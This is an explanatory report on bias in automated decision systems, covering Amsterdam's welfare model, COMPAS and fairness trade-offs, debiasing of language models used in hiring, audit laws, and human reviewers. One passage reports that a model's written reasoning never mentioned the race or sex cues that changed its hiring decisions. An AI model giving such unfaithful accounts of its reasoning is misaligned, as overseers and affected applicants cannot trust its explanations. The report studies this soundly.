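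### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it developed Smart Check, a model for selecting which new welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the faulty applications, and save €2.4 million a year. The model used only 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow, and consulted outside experts.

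The training data still came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that its staff's labels were partly subjective. When it ran the first model on applications from 2021 and 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports obtained the figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

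| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who had done nothing to justify it (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show that the model treated foreign applicants worse, but the last shows that it was wrong more often when it flagged Dutch applicants. Amsterdam chose to make the second row equal across groups, so that each would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

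#### The correction

The city did this by reweighting the training data. For applications that had deserved an investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. For applications that had not deserved one, it did the opposite. Errors on cases with more weight count more during training, so features that correlated with a non-Western nationality became less useful to the new model. The share of people wrongly flagged became almost equal for the two groups.

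Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migrant background. Lighthouse Reports found such a problem with full-time parents. The first model had wrongly flagged them more often than other applicants, and reweighting by nationality widened the gap.

#### The live pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than foreigners, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and found faulty applications at about the same rate as caseworkers had.

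The model probably led to extra investigations because the score at which it flagged people was too low. More than half of its training cases had deserved an investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The threshold would have been easy to raise. Lighthouse Reports could not explain why the bias reversed. Some of the reversal may be chance, since the 1,600 applications included few wrongly flagged people from each group.

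The project's manager wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with so much bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Amsterdam then went back to relying on caseworkers, who were biased too. The city's tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and foreigners, the same pattern as in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the model also meant choosing to keep the old process. The council of welfare recipients and advocates that had opposed Smart Check from the start agreed that this process was discriminatory, but did not think an algorithm was the answer. De Zwart suggested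 that the city instead look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A wrong prediction would then lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.

### COMPAS and two meanings of fair

Amsterdam had to choose between conflicting measures of fairness. The best-known dispute over such measures concerns COMPAS, a score from the American company Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whether to release people before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published by the news organisation ProPublica in 2016, compares the scores of 7,214 defendants with their criminal records over the next two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as higher risk.

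| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years, according to arrest records | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the score biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that defendants with a higher-risk rating were about equally likely to reoffend in both groups, as the last row shows. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the score and argued that ProPublica had used faulty statistics.

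Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a mistake in ProPublica's data raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the last row of the table but made little difference to the false positive rates, so the central finding still holds.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two results follow from each other. For any system that flags people:

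FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate.
- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the system fails to flag.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people differ only in their base rates, the share of people who reoffend. A score works equally well in both by Northpointe's standard, because 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend (a PPV of 0.6). It also misses 30% of the reoffenders in each group.

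| Step | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone flagged (reoffenders flagged ÷ 0.6) | 583 | 350 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

More people in group A reoffend, so the system flags more people there, and 40% of those it flags do not reoffend. Group A has fewer people who do not reoffend, so these mistakes affect a larger share of them. A person in group A who does not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B, although the score contains no penalty for belonging to group A.

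In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions. A score of 70% should mean a 70% chance of reoffending in each group, the average score of people who reoffend should be the same in each group, and the average score of people who do not reoffend should also be the same in each group. A score can meet all three only if its predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. It can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' rates are nearly equal.

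Amsterdam's figures show the same conflict. They imply that the city considered about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others worth investigating. With base rates that far apart, no imperfect model could have made every row of the table equal for both groups.

### What the theorem excuses

Unequal false positive rates do not prove that a developer used race or built the system carelessly. Replacing the software with people would not remove the conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues' proof applies to any method of assigning scores, including a panel of judges.

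But the theorem allows a smaller gap than the one in COMPAS. If the score in the example had a PPV of 0.9 and missed only 10% of reoffenders, the false positive rates would be 10% and 4%, a gap of six points instead of 27. Large gaps occur when base rates differ and predictions are weak, and most predictions about individuals are weak.

The theorem also doesn't determine which measure to equalise. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept its PPV equal for both groups, lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. If the PPVs could differ slightly, many more combinations of error rates would be possible. The best combination depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If a high score means jail, the false positive rate matters a great deal, because it is the risk that someone who would not have reoffended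 loses their freedom. If a high score brings help, the false negative rate matters more, because the people the system misses go without that help.

The theorem also does not show that every part of a gap is free of bias. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she accounted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. The remaining difference could reflect legitimate information from the COMPAS questionnaire or proxies for race, and the published scores do not show which.

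### Could untrained people do as well?

COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, compared with 55% for a prediction that none of ProPublica's defendants would reoffend. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 online volunteers to make the same predictions from short descriptions of the defendants. Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism* reports that the volunteers were right 63% of the time on average, and 67% when the researchers pooled their answers. A simple model that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions also reached 67%, so COMPAS had no skill, as defined in the section on prediction, beyond those two facts. The volunteers' predictions also showed racial disparities.

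The experiment made the task easier than it is in a courtroom. The volunteers saw a few useful facts about each defendant and learned after every answer whether they had been right. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result, then varied the conditions. For violent crime, where only 11% of defendants were arrested again, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Volunteers were right 83% of the time with feedback, but only 60% of the time without it, because without feedback they overestimated the risk.

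Predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence would also score 89%, so Lin and colleagues also tested how well people and software ranked defendants by risk. In one set of records with more detail about each person, the half whom volunteers considered riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for an existing risk score and 80% for the researchers' own model.

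Software can clearly beat untrained people when there is more information to weigh, but these experiments did not test judges. The section on which judgements to keep from AI covers the evidence on bail decisions and the EU's ban on some kinds of crime prediction.

### Arrests are not crimes

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about fairness but labelled people as reoffenders in much the same way, by whether police had arrested and charged them again. Chouldechova points out that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people labelled as not reoffending had probably committed another offence.

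If police caught the same share of offenders in every group, the recorded base rates would all be too low, but groups that reoffend equally would still have equal rates. Suppose instead that 500 out of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, and police arrest 400 of them in one group and 300 in the other, where they patrol less. The recorded base rates are then 40% and 30%. A developer could cite the theorem to explain why the false positive rates differ, but the difference in base rates would come entirely from policing. Checking the score against its label would not reveal this, as with the health program that used cost in place of illness. Nobody knows how much of the gap between 51% and 39% in Broward County comes from policing.

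### A Dutch probation score with the wrong formulas

On 12 February 2026, the Dutch probation service paused OxRec, an algorithm it used to estimate the risk of reoffending when advising prosecutors and judges. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid (2026), the country's justice inspectorate, had found that the software contained swapped formulas and so had never predicted the risk accurately. The inspectorate calculated that about a quarter of the recommendations had used a wrong risk level. The government's answers to parliament, published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), give separate figures of about 21% for reoffending in general and 6% for violent reoffending.

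This was a programming error, not proxy bias, but the inspectorate also objected to two of OxRec's features, a neighbourhood score and income, because they could lead to indirect discrimination. In a second set of answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the government replied that such features correlate with reoffending and that using them can be lawful under strict conditions. The correlation alone does not rule out indirect discrimination, because it could come partly from the link between neighbourhood and origin or from heavier policing.

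The Dutch justice ministry plans to bring OxRec back once the probation service has made all the improvements, because it thinks the algorithm helps make advice efficient and consistent. Deciding whether a defendant's neighbourhood should count against them will be harder than correcting the formulas.

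## Can the bias be taken out of the model?

A developer who finds proxy bias in a model can remove some of its inputs, retrain it, change the cut-off for its scores or, if it is a language model, tell it to be fair. Each repair can reduce bias, but most fail harder tests or create a new problem.

### Removing names and postcodes

The simplest fix is to hide applicants' names. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested this on 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format, putting 12 men's and 12 women's names on each. Five language models scored the CVs from 1 to 10, and a woman's name added an average of 0.16 points. When software replaced the names with a placeholder, almost all of that advantage disappeared.

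Replacing the name with a placeholder was almost bound to remove the gap in scores, because the two versions of each CV differed only in the name. The experiment confirms that the models were reacting to the name, but it can't show what would happen with real CVs, where men and women also differ in their hobbies, schools and career breaks. The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse to score 42% of the CVs that contained it.

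*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) examined what anonymous CVs still reveal about applicants. The researchers had a language model write 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. The models they tested identified the applicant's ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.93 to nearly 1, and sex with scores of 0.91 to 0.98. Although the qualifications were the same, the 18 models in the study tended to favour CVs with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. The researchers chose stereotypes, such as baking for women and building computers for men, so ethnicity and sex are probably harder to identify from a typical real CV.

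Most of the information about ethnicity came from the languages listed on the CVs. Without them, the F1 score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash for identifying ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13. An employer could delete languages from every CV, but would lose information about a real qualification for many jobs.

Illinois law bars employers from using zip codes (American postcodes) as a proxy for a protected class, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL HB3773* (2024). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers decisions from recruitment to dismissal (Foley & Lardner, *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment*, 2025). A model without the postcode can still use the applicant's school or languages as a proxy, which is the problem of redundant encoding again. But the law also forbids any use of AI that has the effect of discriminating, whichever feature is responsible,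 so legislators don't have to guess the proxy in advance.

### Changing the training

Developers who reweight the training data, as Amsterdam did, often use this formula for each case:

weight = (group's share of all cases × outcome's share of all cases) ÷ share of cases with both

Suppose an employer once hired 40 of 400 women and 160 of 600 men.

| Past applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
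|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 40 | 2.00 | 80 |
| Women rejected | 360 | 0.89 | 320 |
| Men hired | 160 | 0.75 | 120 |
| Men rejected | 440 | 1.09 | 480 |

After weighting, the hiring rate is 20% for both sexes. If a word such as "women's" predicted rejection only because it marked an applicant as a woman, penalising it no longer reduces the model's error. But the formula removes the whole gap in hiring rates, whether it came from prejudice or a real difference in qualifications. It also balances only the groups that the developer included. In Amsterdam, the bias reversed when the city ran the reweighted model on new applications.

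Adversarial training uses two models. One predicts the label, while the other (the adversary) tries to guess the protected trait from the first model's internal numbers or its output. Training adjusts the first model to minimise:

error in predicting the label − a × adversary's error in guessing the trait

A larger value of a puts more emphasis on hiding the trait and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. However, a model that beats one adversary may still contain the information. In 2018, Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg used the method on models that classified tweets. Even when the adversary could no longer guess the writers' traits, a new classifier trained afterwards recovered some of them.

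Counterfactual fine-tuning trains a model to give the same answer to two texts that differ only in a sign of group membership. The attempt to repair Llama's dialect bias used this method, and it narrowed the gap for some traits but widened it for others.

Chatbot developers already retrain their models on a large scale to make them follow instructions and behave acceptably, a stage called alignment. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, studied its effect on hiring decisions in 177 occupations. The candidates' profiles stated their sex, race and any disability, so the models did not have to infer them from proxies. The aligned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Across ten models compared before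 and after alignment, the advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large afterwards, and the penalty for disabled candidates was more than twice as large.

Those increases are less alarming than they sound, because before alignment the models gave almost no weight to qualifications either, and those weights rose by 235–352%. The weights on being a woman and being Black rose somewhat more (396% and 413%), and the weight on disability rose less (152%). Even so, alignment did not produce neutral decisions. One possible reason for the difference between groups is that developers write less about disability. In the OLMo 3 model's public data for safety training, text advocating equality for disabled people was 34% less common than the equivalent text about gender and 40% less common than that about race.

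### A separate cut-off for each group

An employer can also leave the model as it is and change the score an applicant needs. In the earlier example, the two groups were equally able, but the test was less reliable for group B. With a cut-off of 60, the employer hired 15% of group A and 3% of group B. Lowering the cut-off for group B to about 56 would raise its hiring rate to 15%.

But the test would still be poor at finding the most able people in group B. The people hired from group B would have an average ability of about 59, compared with 65 for those hired from group A. A manager who noticed this could wrongly conclude that group B was less able, when the cause was the test.

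The method also requires the employer to know each applicant's group and treat the groups differently, which is normally direct discrimination. In the United States, the 1991 statute that confirmed the disparate impact doctrine also forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who adopted separate cut-offs to avoid a disparate impact claim would therefore risk a different discrimination claim.

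### Telling a language model to be fair

Instructions are the cheapest repair for a language model, and they seemed to work in an early test by Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They wrote short profiles for 70 kinds of decision, such as job offers and visas, and varied the person's age, sex and race. They then asked Anthropic's Claude 2 for a yes or no, and measured discrimination against a baseline of a white man of 60:

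discrimination score = log-odds of "yes" for the person − log-odds of "yes" for the baseline

The score is the difference between the other person's log-odds and the baseline man's, where log-odds are log(p ÷ (1 − p)) and p is the probability of "yes". If the baseline man has a 50% chance, a score of 1 means the other person has a 73% chance. Without special instructions, Claude 2 favoured women and people who were not white, and disadvantaged people over 60. Tamkin and colleagues then told the model that using protected characteristics was illegal, or asked it to imagine a profile without them. The average score fell to about 0.15, equivalent to a 54% chance instead of 50%, and the decisions still correlated at 0.92 with the original ones. They warned that longer documents, such as full CVs, might give different results.

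#### Adding details about the employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated this kind of test with four different anti-bias instructions and real CVs from the IT industry. In the simple version, the bias was close to zero. They then kept the same instructions but added details an employer might realistically include, such as the company's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page. When the text came from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates for interview 6–9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same CV. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

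Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the bias. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's page made little difference, so they probably don't explain the direction of the bias.

Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. Suppose a name adds 0.15 to the log-odds of an interview. The name raises the share of candidates a model approves by only 0.3 percentage points if that share starts at 98%, but by almost 4 points if it starts at 50%. A test that nearly everyone passes or fails can therefore hide a preference that would show up when the employer changes the standard. This can't explain everything, since the details about the company could also change the preference itself. In either case, an employer has to test the prompt it actually uses.

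Reading the model's reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the cue to the candidate's race or sex changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

Later tests of instructions have mostly been discouraging. When Hoffstedde and colleagues told their five models to disregard names and gender, the advantage for women's names fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points, which could be due to chance. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two changes to the prompt were ineffective. Most models in that study rated women as more hirable than men but recommended lower pay for them, so an employer who checked only the hiring scores would have missed the pay gap.

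In a test of marking, instructions also failed to remove the bias. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models with a prompt that told them not to penalise grammar, spelling or non-standard English. Both still marked work down for its writing style, and the effects ranged from medium to very large.

### Editing the model's internal numbers

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model itself. As a language model reads, it represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers. The researchers recorded these lists for short profiles of white and Black people and averaged them for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model's representation of race varies. They then changed every list, v, as the model read a CV:

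new v = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far the list lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If white names average 4 and Black names average 2, the midpoint is 3. A CV at 3.8 moves to 3, as does every other CV, and the rest of the information stays the same. The researchers made this edit at every layer of the model, for both race and sex. Because every CV gets the same edit, nobody has to know an applicant's group.

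In four open models, the edit reduced the gap in interview rates to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college alumni group, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. This is impressive because the researchers had found the direction using different texts. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general ability, by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

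An employer that rents a commercial chatbot can't use this method because it has no access to the model's internal numbers. The tests also covered only two races and two sexes, didn't cover age or disability, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions.

Research published since then gives other reasons for caution:

- **The information can remain.** *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested edits that switch the gender a model represents. In the small model Llama-2-7B, a new classifier could recover the original gender 78% of the time before any edit, and 89–99% of the time after three existing methods. A new method reduced this to 63%, but also removed some information about people's professions. These edits push a model towards the other gender instead of a midpoint, so the figures may not apply to the method of Karvonen and Marks.
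- **A better bias score can conceal worse answers.** *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) found that an edit could make a model answer "unknown" even when the correct answer named a group.
- **Changing the internal signal may not help the people concerned.** In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), one edit to a speech recogniser made teenagers' speech look more like that of people in their forties, and their word error rate fell by 0.44 points. Another edit moved men's speech almost completely towards women's in one layer, but most of the shift faded in later layers and the men's error rate rose by 0.12 points. These edits also required knowing each speaker's group.

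### Better evidence and better labels

Better evidence about individuals, unlike these repairs, gives a model less reason to use group information. Wang and colleagues found a sign of this in language models, where alignment added a further penalty of about 5–7% for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates when their profiles left out work experience.

A longer test gives better evidence, but reliability gets expensive. If an employer gives k tests of equal quality, and their errors are independent, the reliability of the average is:

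kλ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)λ)

Starting from a reliability of 0.3, and with group averages ten points apart as before, the results are:

| Amount of testing | Reliability | Gap between two applicants with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 test | 0.3 | 7 points |
| 3.5 times as much | 0.6 | 4 points |
| 21 times as much | 0.9 | 1 point |

Few applicants would sit 21 tests. A different kind of test, such as a sample of the actual work, may be more reliable for the same effort. But if every test has the same fault, such as marking down a dialect, averaging more tests will not remove it.

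More testing doesn't help with a wrong label either. The researchers who replaced cost with illness as the label for choosing patients already had the diagnoses they needed, but other organisations would have to collect new data. Rotterdam could have trained its fraud model only on people it had checked at random, which would have removed the distortion from tips and themed checks. But by the city's figures, random checks would have found about 11 fewer breaches per 100 checks than the model did, and someone would still have had to separate fraud from honest mistakes.

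### Choosing among equally accurate models

Two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for 100 places. One model selects 80 men and 20 women, the other selects 65 men and 35 women, and in both cases 70 of the 100 people selected do well. The second model selects 15 more women with no loss in performance. This raises the ratio of women's selection rate to men's from 0.25 to 0.54, which is still below the four-fifths threshold.

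Under American disparate impact law, a company can justify a selection process that disadvantages a group. The plaintiff can then argue that another process would serve the company equally well with less harm (*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, 2024). *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that the company should have to show that it made a reasonable search for such an alternative before it used the model. This makes practical sense because applicants lack the training data and the means to build rival models. However, the Justice Department's opinion against the EEOC's reading of disparate impact makes federal agencies less likely to press employers to search.

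If a developer trains 200 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap between groups, luck will account for some of that result, so the developer should measure the gap again on people whose data wasn't used to choose the model. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) raises a different objection, which is that if many models are equally good, an applicant's rejection may depend on which one the employer happened to pick. The paper argues that this uncertainty can be greater for minorities, and that under Canadian law it could itself count as a discriminatory burden.

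### What New York's audits check

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have hiring and promotion software audited every year and to publish a summary. The auditor must be independent of both the employer and the vendor. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that an audit must calculate selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit must then give each group's impact ratio, the ratio used in the four-fifths rule.

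The law doesn't require employers to do anything about the result, although other discrimination laws still apply. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits cover only race and gender, so they would miss the age discrimination alleged against Workday. An audit may also combine data from several employers, even if they used the software for different kinds of job. The pymetrics data showed that pooling can hide a large gap in a particular position.

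Employers can also conclude that the law doesn't apply to them. The law covers software only if an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An employer may avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters give more weight to something else.

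In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the law's first two years and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. The agency had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same material. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

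The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, because rejected applicants rarely know what software an employer used, let alone whether an auditor tested it. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a study of how such tools affect employees.

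### Why auditors need to know people's race

Nobody can calculate an impact ratio without knowing who belongs to each group. Gaps in this data limited both the pymetrics study and the case against Workday. New York doesn't let auditors infer missing race or sex data from other information. This rule avoids errors and protects privacy, but it leaves some applicants out of the calculation.

In the European Union, data protection law tightly limits the processing of especially sensitive information, including ethnic origin and health. Sex and age are not in this category. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for bias checks, but only for providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, extends this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI. A city that buys a model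 to score permit applications could therefore use data on ethnic origin to check it for bias, even if the law does not class the model as high-risk.

The conditions are strict. An organisation must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the storage period has ended. The European Commission had proposed that the processing need only be "necessary", but the Council and Parliament changed this to "strictly necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). European data protection authorities had asked for the stricter standard in January, the National Law Review reported.

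The wider permission does not require anyone to check for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to do so, but for hiring software and similar systems this duty now starts on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

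## Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

Most organisations that use AI to judge people also have a human reviewer. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. No repair reliably removes proxy bias from a model, so it matters a great deal whether these reviewers catch it.

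A reviewer can find out what the data leave out. If a CV shows two years without a job, a recruiter can phone the applicant and ask why. In Rotterdam, the fraud model could not read the caseworkers' comments, but a colleague could have. An applicant can also argue with a reviewer, and a court can question the reviewer about the reasons for a decision.

Human review doesn't help if the reviewer simply agrees with the machine. Psychologists call the tendency to defer to an automated system "automation bias". A person may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. This tendency may help explain why doctors corrected so little of the bias in the American health program that used health care costs as a proxy for illness.

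### Reviewers with a biased assistant

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people correct a biased AI. They analyzed results from 528 people in the United States, whom they recruited through an online survey platform without requiring hiring experience.

Each participant read a job description and five CVs, all with men's names. Two white candidates and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Names and student societies, such as an Asian Student Union, indicated the candidates' race. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

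They did this four times, first without AI and then with three sets of simulated AI recommendations in random order. The researchers generated the recommendations themselves to control the amount of bias. The neutral set recommended one white and one non-white candidate. The severely biased set recommended candidates of only one race. The moderately biased set favoured one race about as strongly as three real embedding models did when the researchers had them rank the same kind of CV.

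The researchers discarded any answer that included the unqualified candidate. Every remaining answer therefore gave two places to one race and one place to the other. These are the results for well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
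| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. The pattern was similar for badly paid jobs.

The 90% is not white candidates' share of the interviews, since the other group always got at least one of the three places. With severe bias towards white candidates, each white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each non-white candidate about 55%, a ratio of 0.58. With moderate bias, the ratio was 0.71. Both would fail the four-fifths rule. Without AI, everyone's chance was about 75%.

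The experiment made it easy to go along with the AI. The four serious candidates were equally good, so participants who followed the recommendations never had to pass over a better person. Each participant also saw only one moderately biased set of recommendations and could not have recognised the bias from it, because an unbiased AI would sometimes recommend two white candidates too. Real reviewers have a similar problem, because they examine one case at a time and bias often shows only across hundreds.

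#### What reduced the effect

To test a possible remedy, the study had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates and others take it afterwards. The test is a timed sorting exercise that measures how readily a person links racial groups with high or low status. Bias dropped by 13% among those who took it first, according to the University of Washington.

The paper supports a weaker claim. The order of the tasks affected how closely people's choices matched racial stereotypes, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. The analysis also did not find that the test specifically reduced people's reliance on the AI.

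Distrust of the AI helped only some of the time. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by an average of only 4 percentage points when it followed a common stereotype, such as white men for well-paid jobs, but by 49 points when it went against the stereotype. They may have found the familiar prejudice easier to recognise. A proxy nobody has thought of, such as a verb more common on men's CVs, would be harder still to spot. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, although few of these participants were professionals.

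### Does a better AI make a worse reviewer?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua ran an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 job applicants purely on mathematical ability and were paid a bonus for accuracy. The profiles came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so there was a correct answer for every applicant. Some recruiters worked alone. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they knew how accurate it was.

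Dell'Acqua expected recruiters to make less effort with a better AI. In the theory behind the experiment, careful checking always finds the right answer but takes effort, so a reviewer checks only when the AI is likely enough to be wrong. Suppose that threshold is a 20% chance of error. A reviewer whose AI is 75% accurate checks every case and gets them all right. A reviewer whose AI is 85% accurate accepts every recommendation and gets 15% of the cases wrong, so the better AI leads to worse decisions.

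| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than anyone else, which fits the theory. The accuracy figures hardly support it, because the difference between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance. The group with the weaker AI did better on a measure that also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The extra ten seconds helped very little, probably because the applications contained little evidence of mathematical ability. The theory assumes that a reviewer who looks harder will find the right answer, which a real reviewer can't do when the evidence is weak.

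Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws almost the opposite lesson from the same table. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but overruling it lowered their accuracy to 74%. Even recruiters whose AI was nearly perfect overruled it often enough to be wrong in 15% of cases. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

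That conclusion is reasonable when the target is as measurable as a maths score, but not when the model's label is wrong. If an AI predicts a prejudiced supervisor's ratings, a reviewer who overrules it will look less accurate against those ratings even when the reviewer is right about the applicant. Dell'Acqua's main analysis also did not compare how recruiters treated different groups of applicants, so it cannot show whether overruling the AI made selection more or less fair.

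### What the AI does before the review

Both experiments gave reviewers the applications themselves. At work, AI may already have shaped what a reviewer reads. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who use generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI was defining the qualifications for jobs, drafting the criteria for judging interviews and summarising what candidates had said.

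A recruiter who reads only a summary cannot tell that speech recognition misheard the candidate or that the summary left out the best answer. If AI also drafted the criteria, checking the score against those criteria will not reveal that they reward the wrong thing. Reviewers can overrule the result, but they have little reason to when they cannot see these errors.

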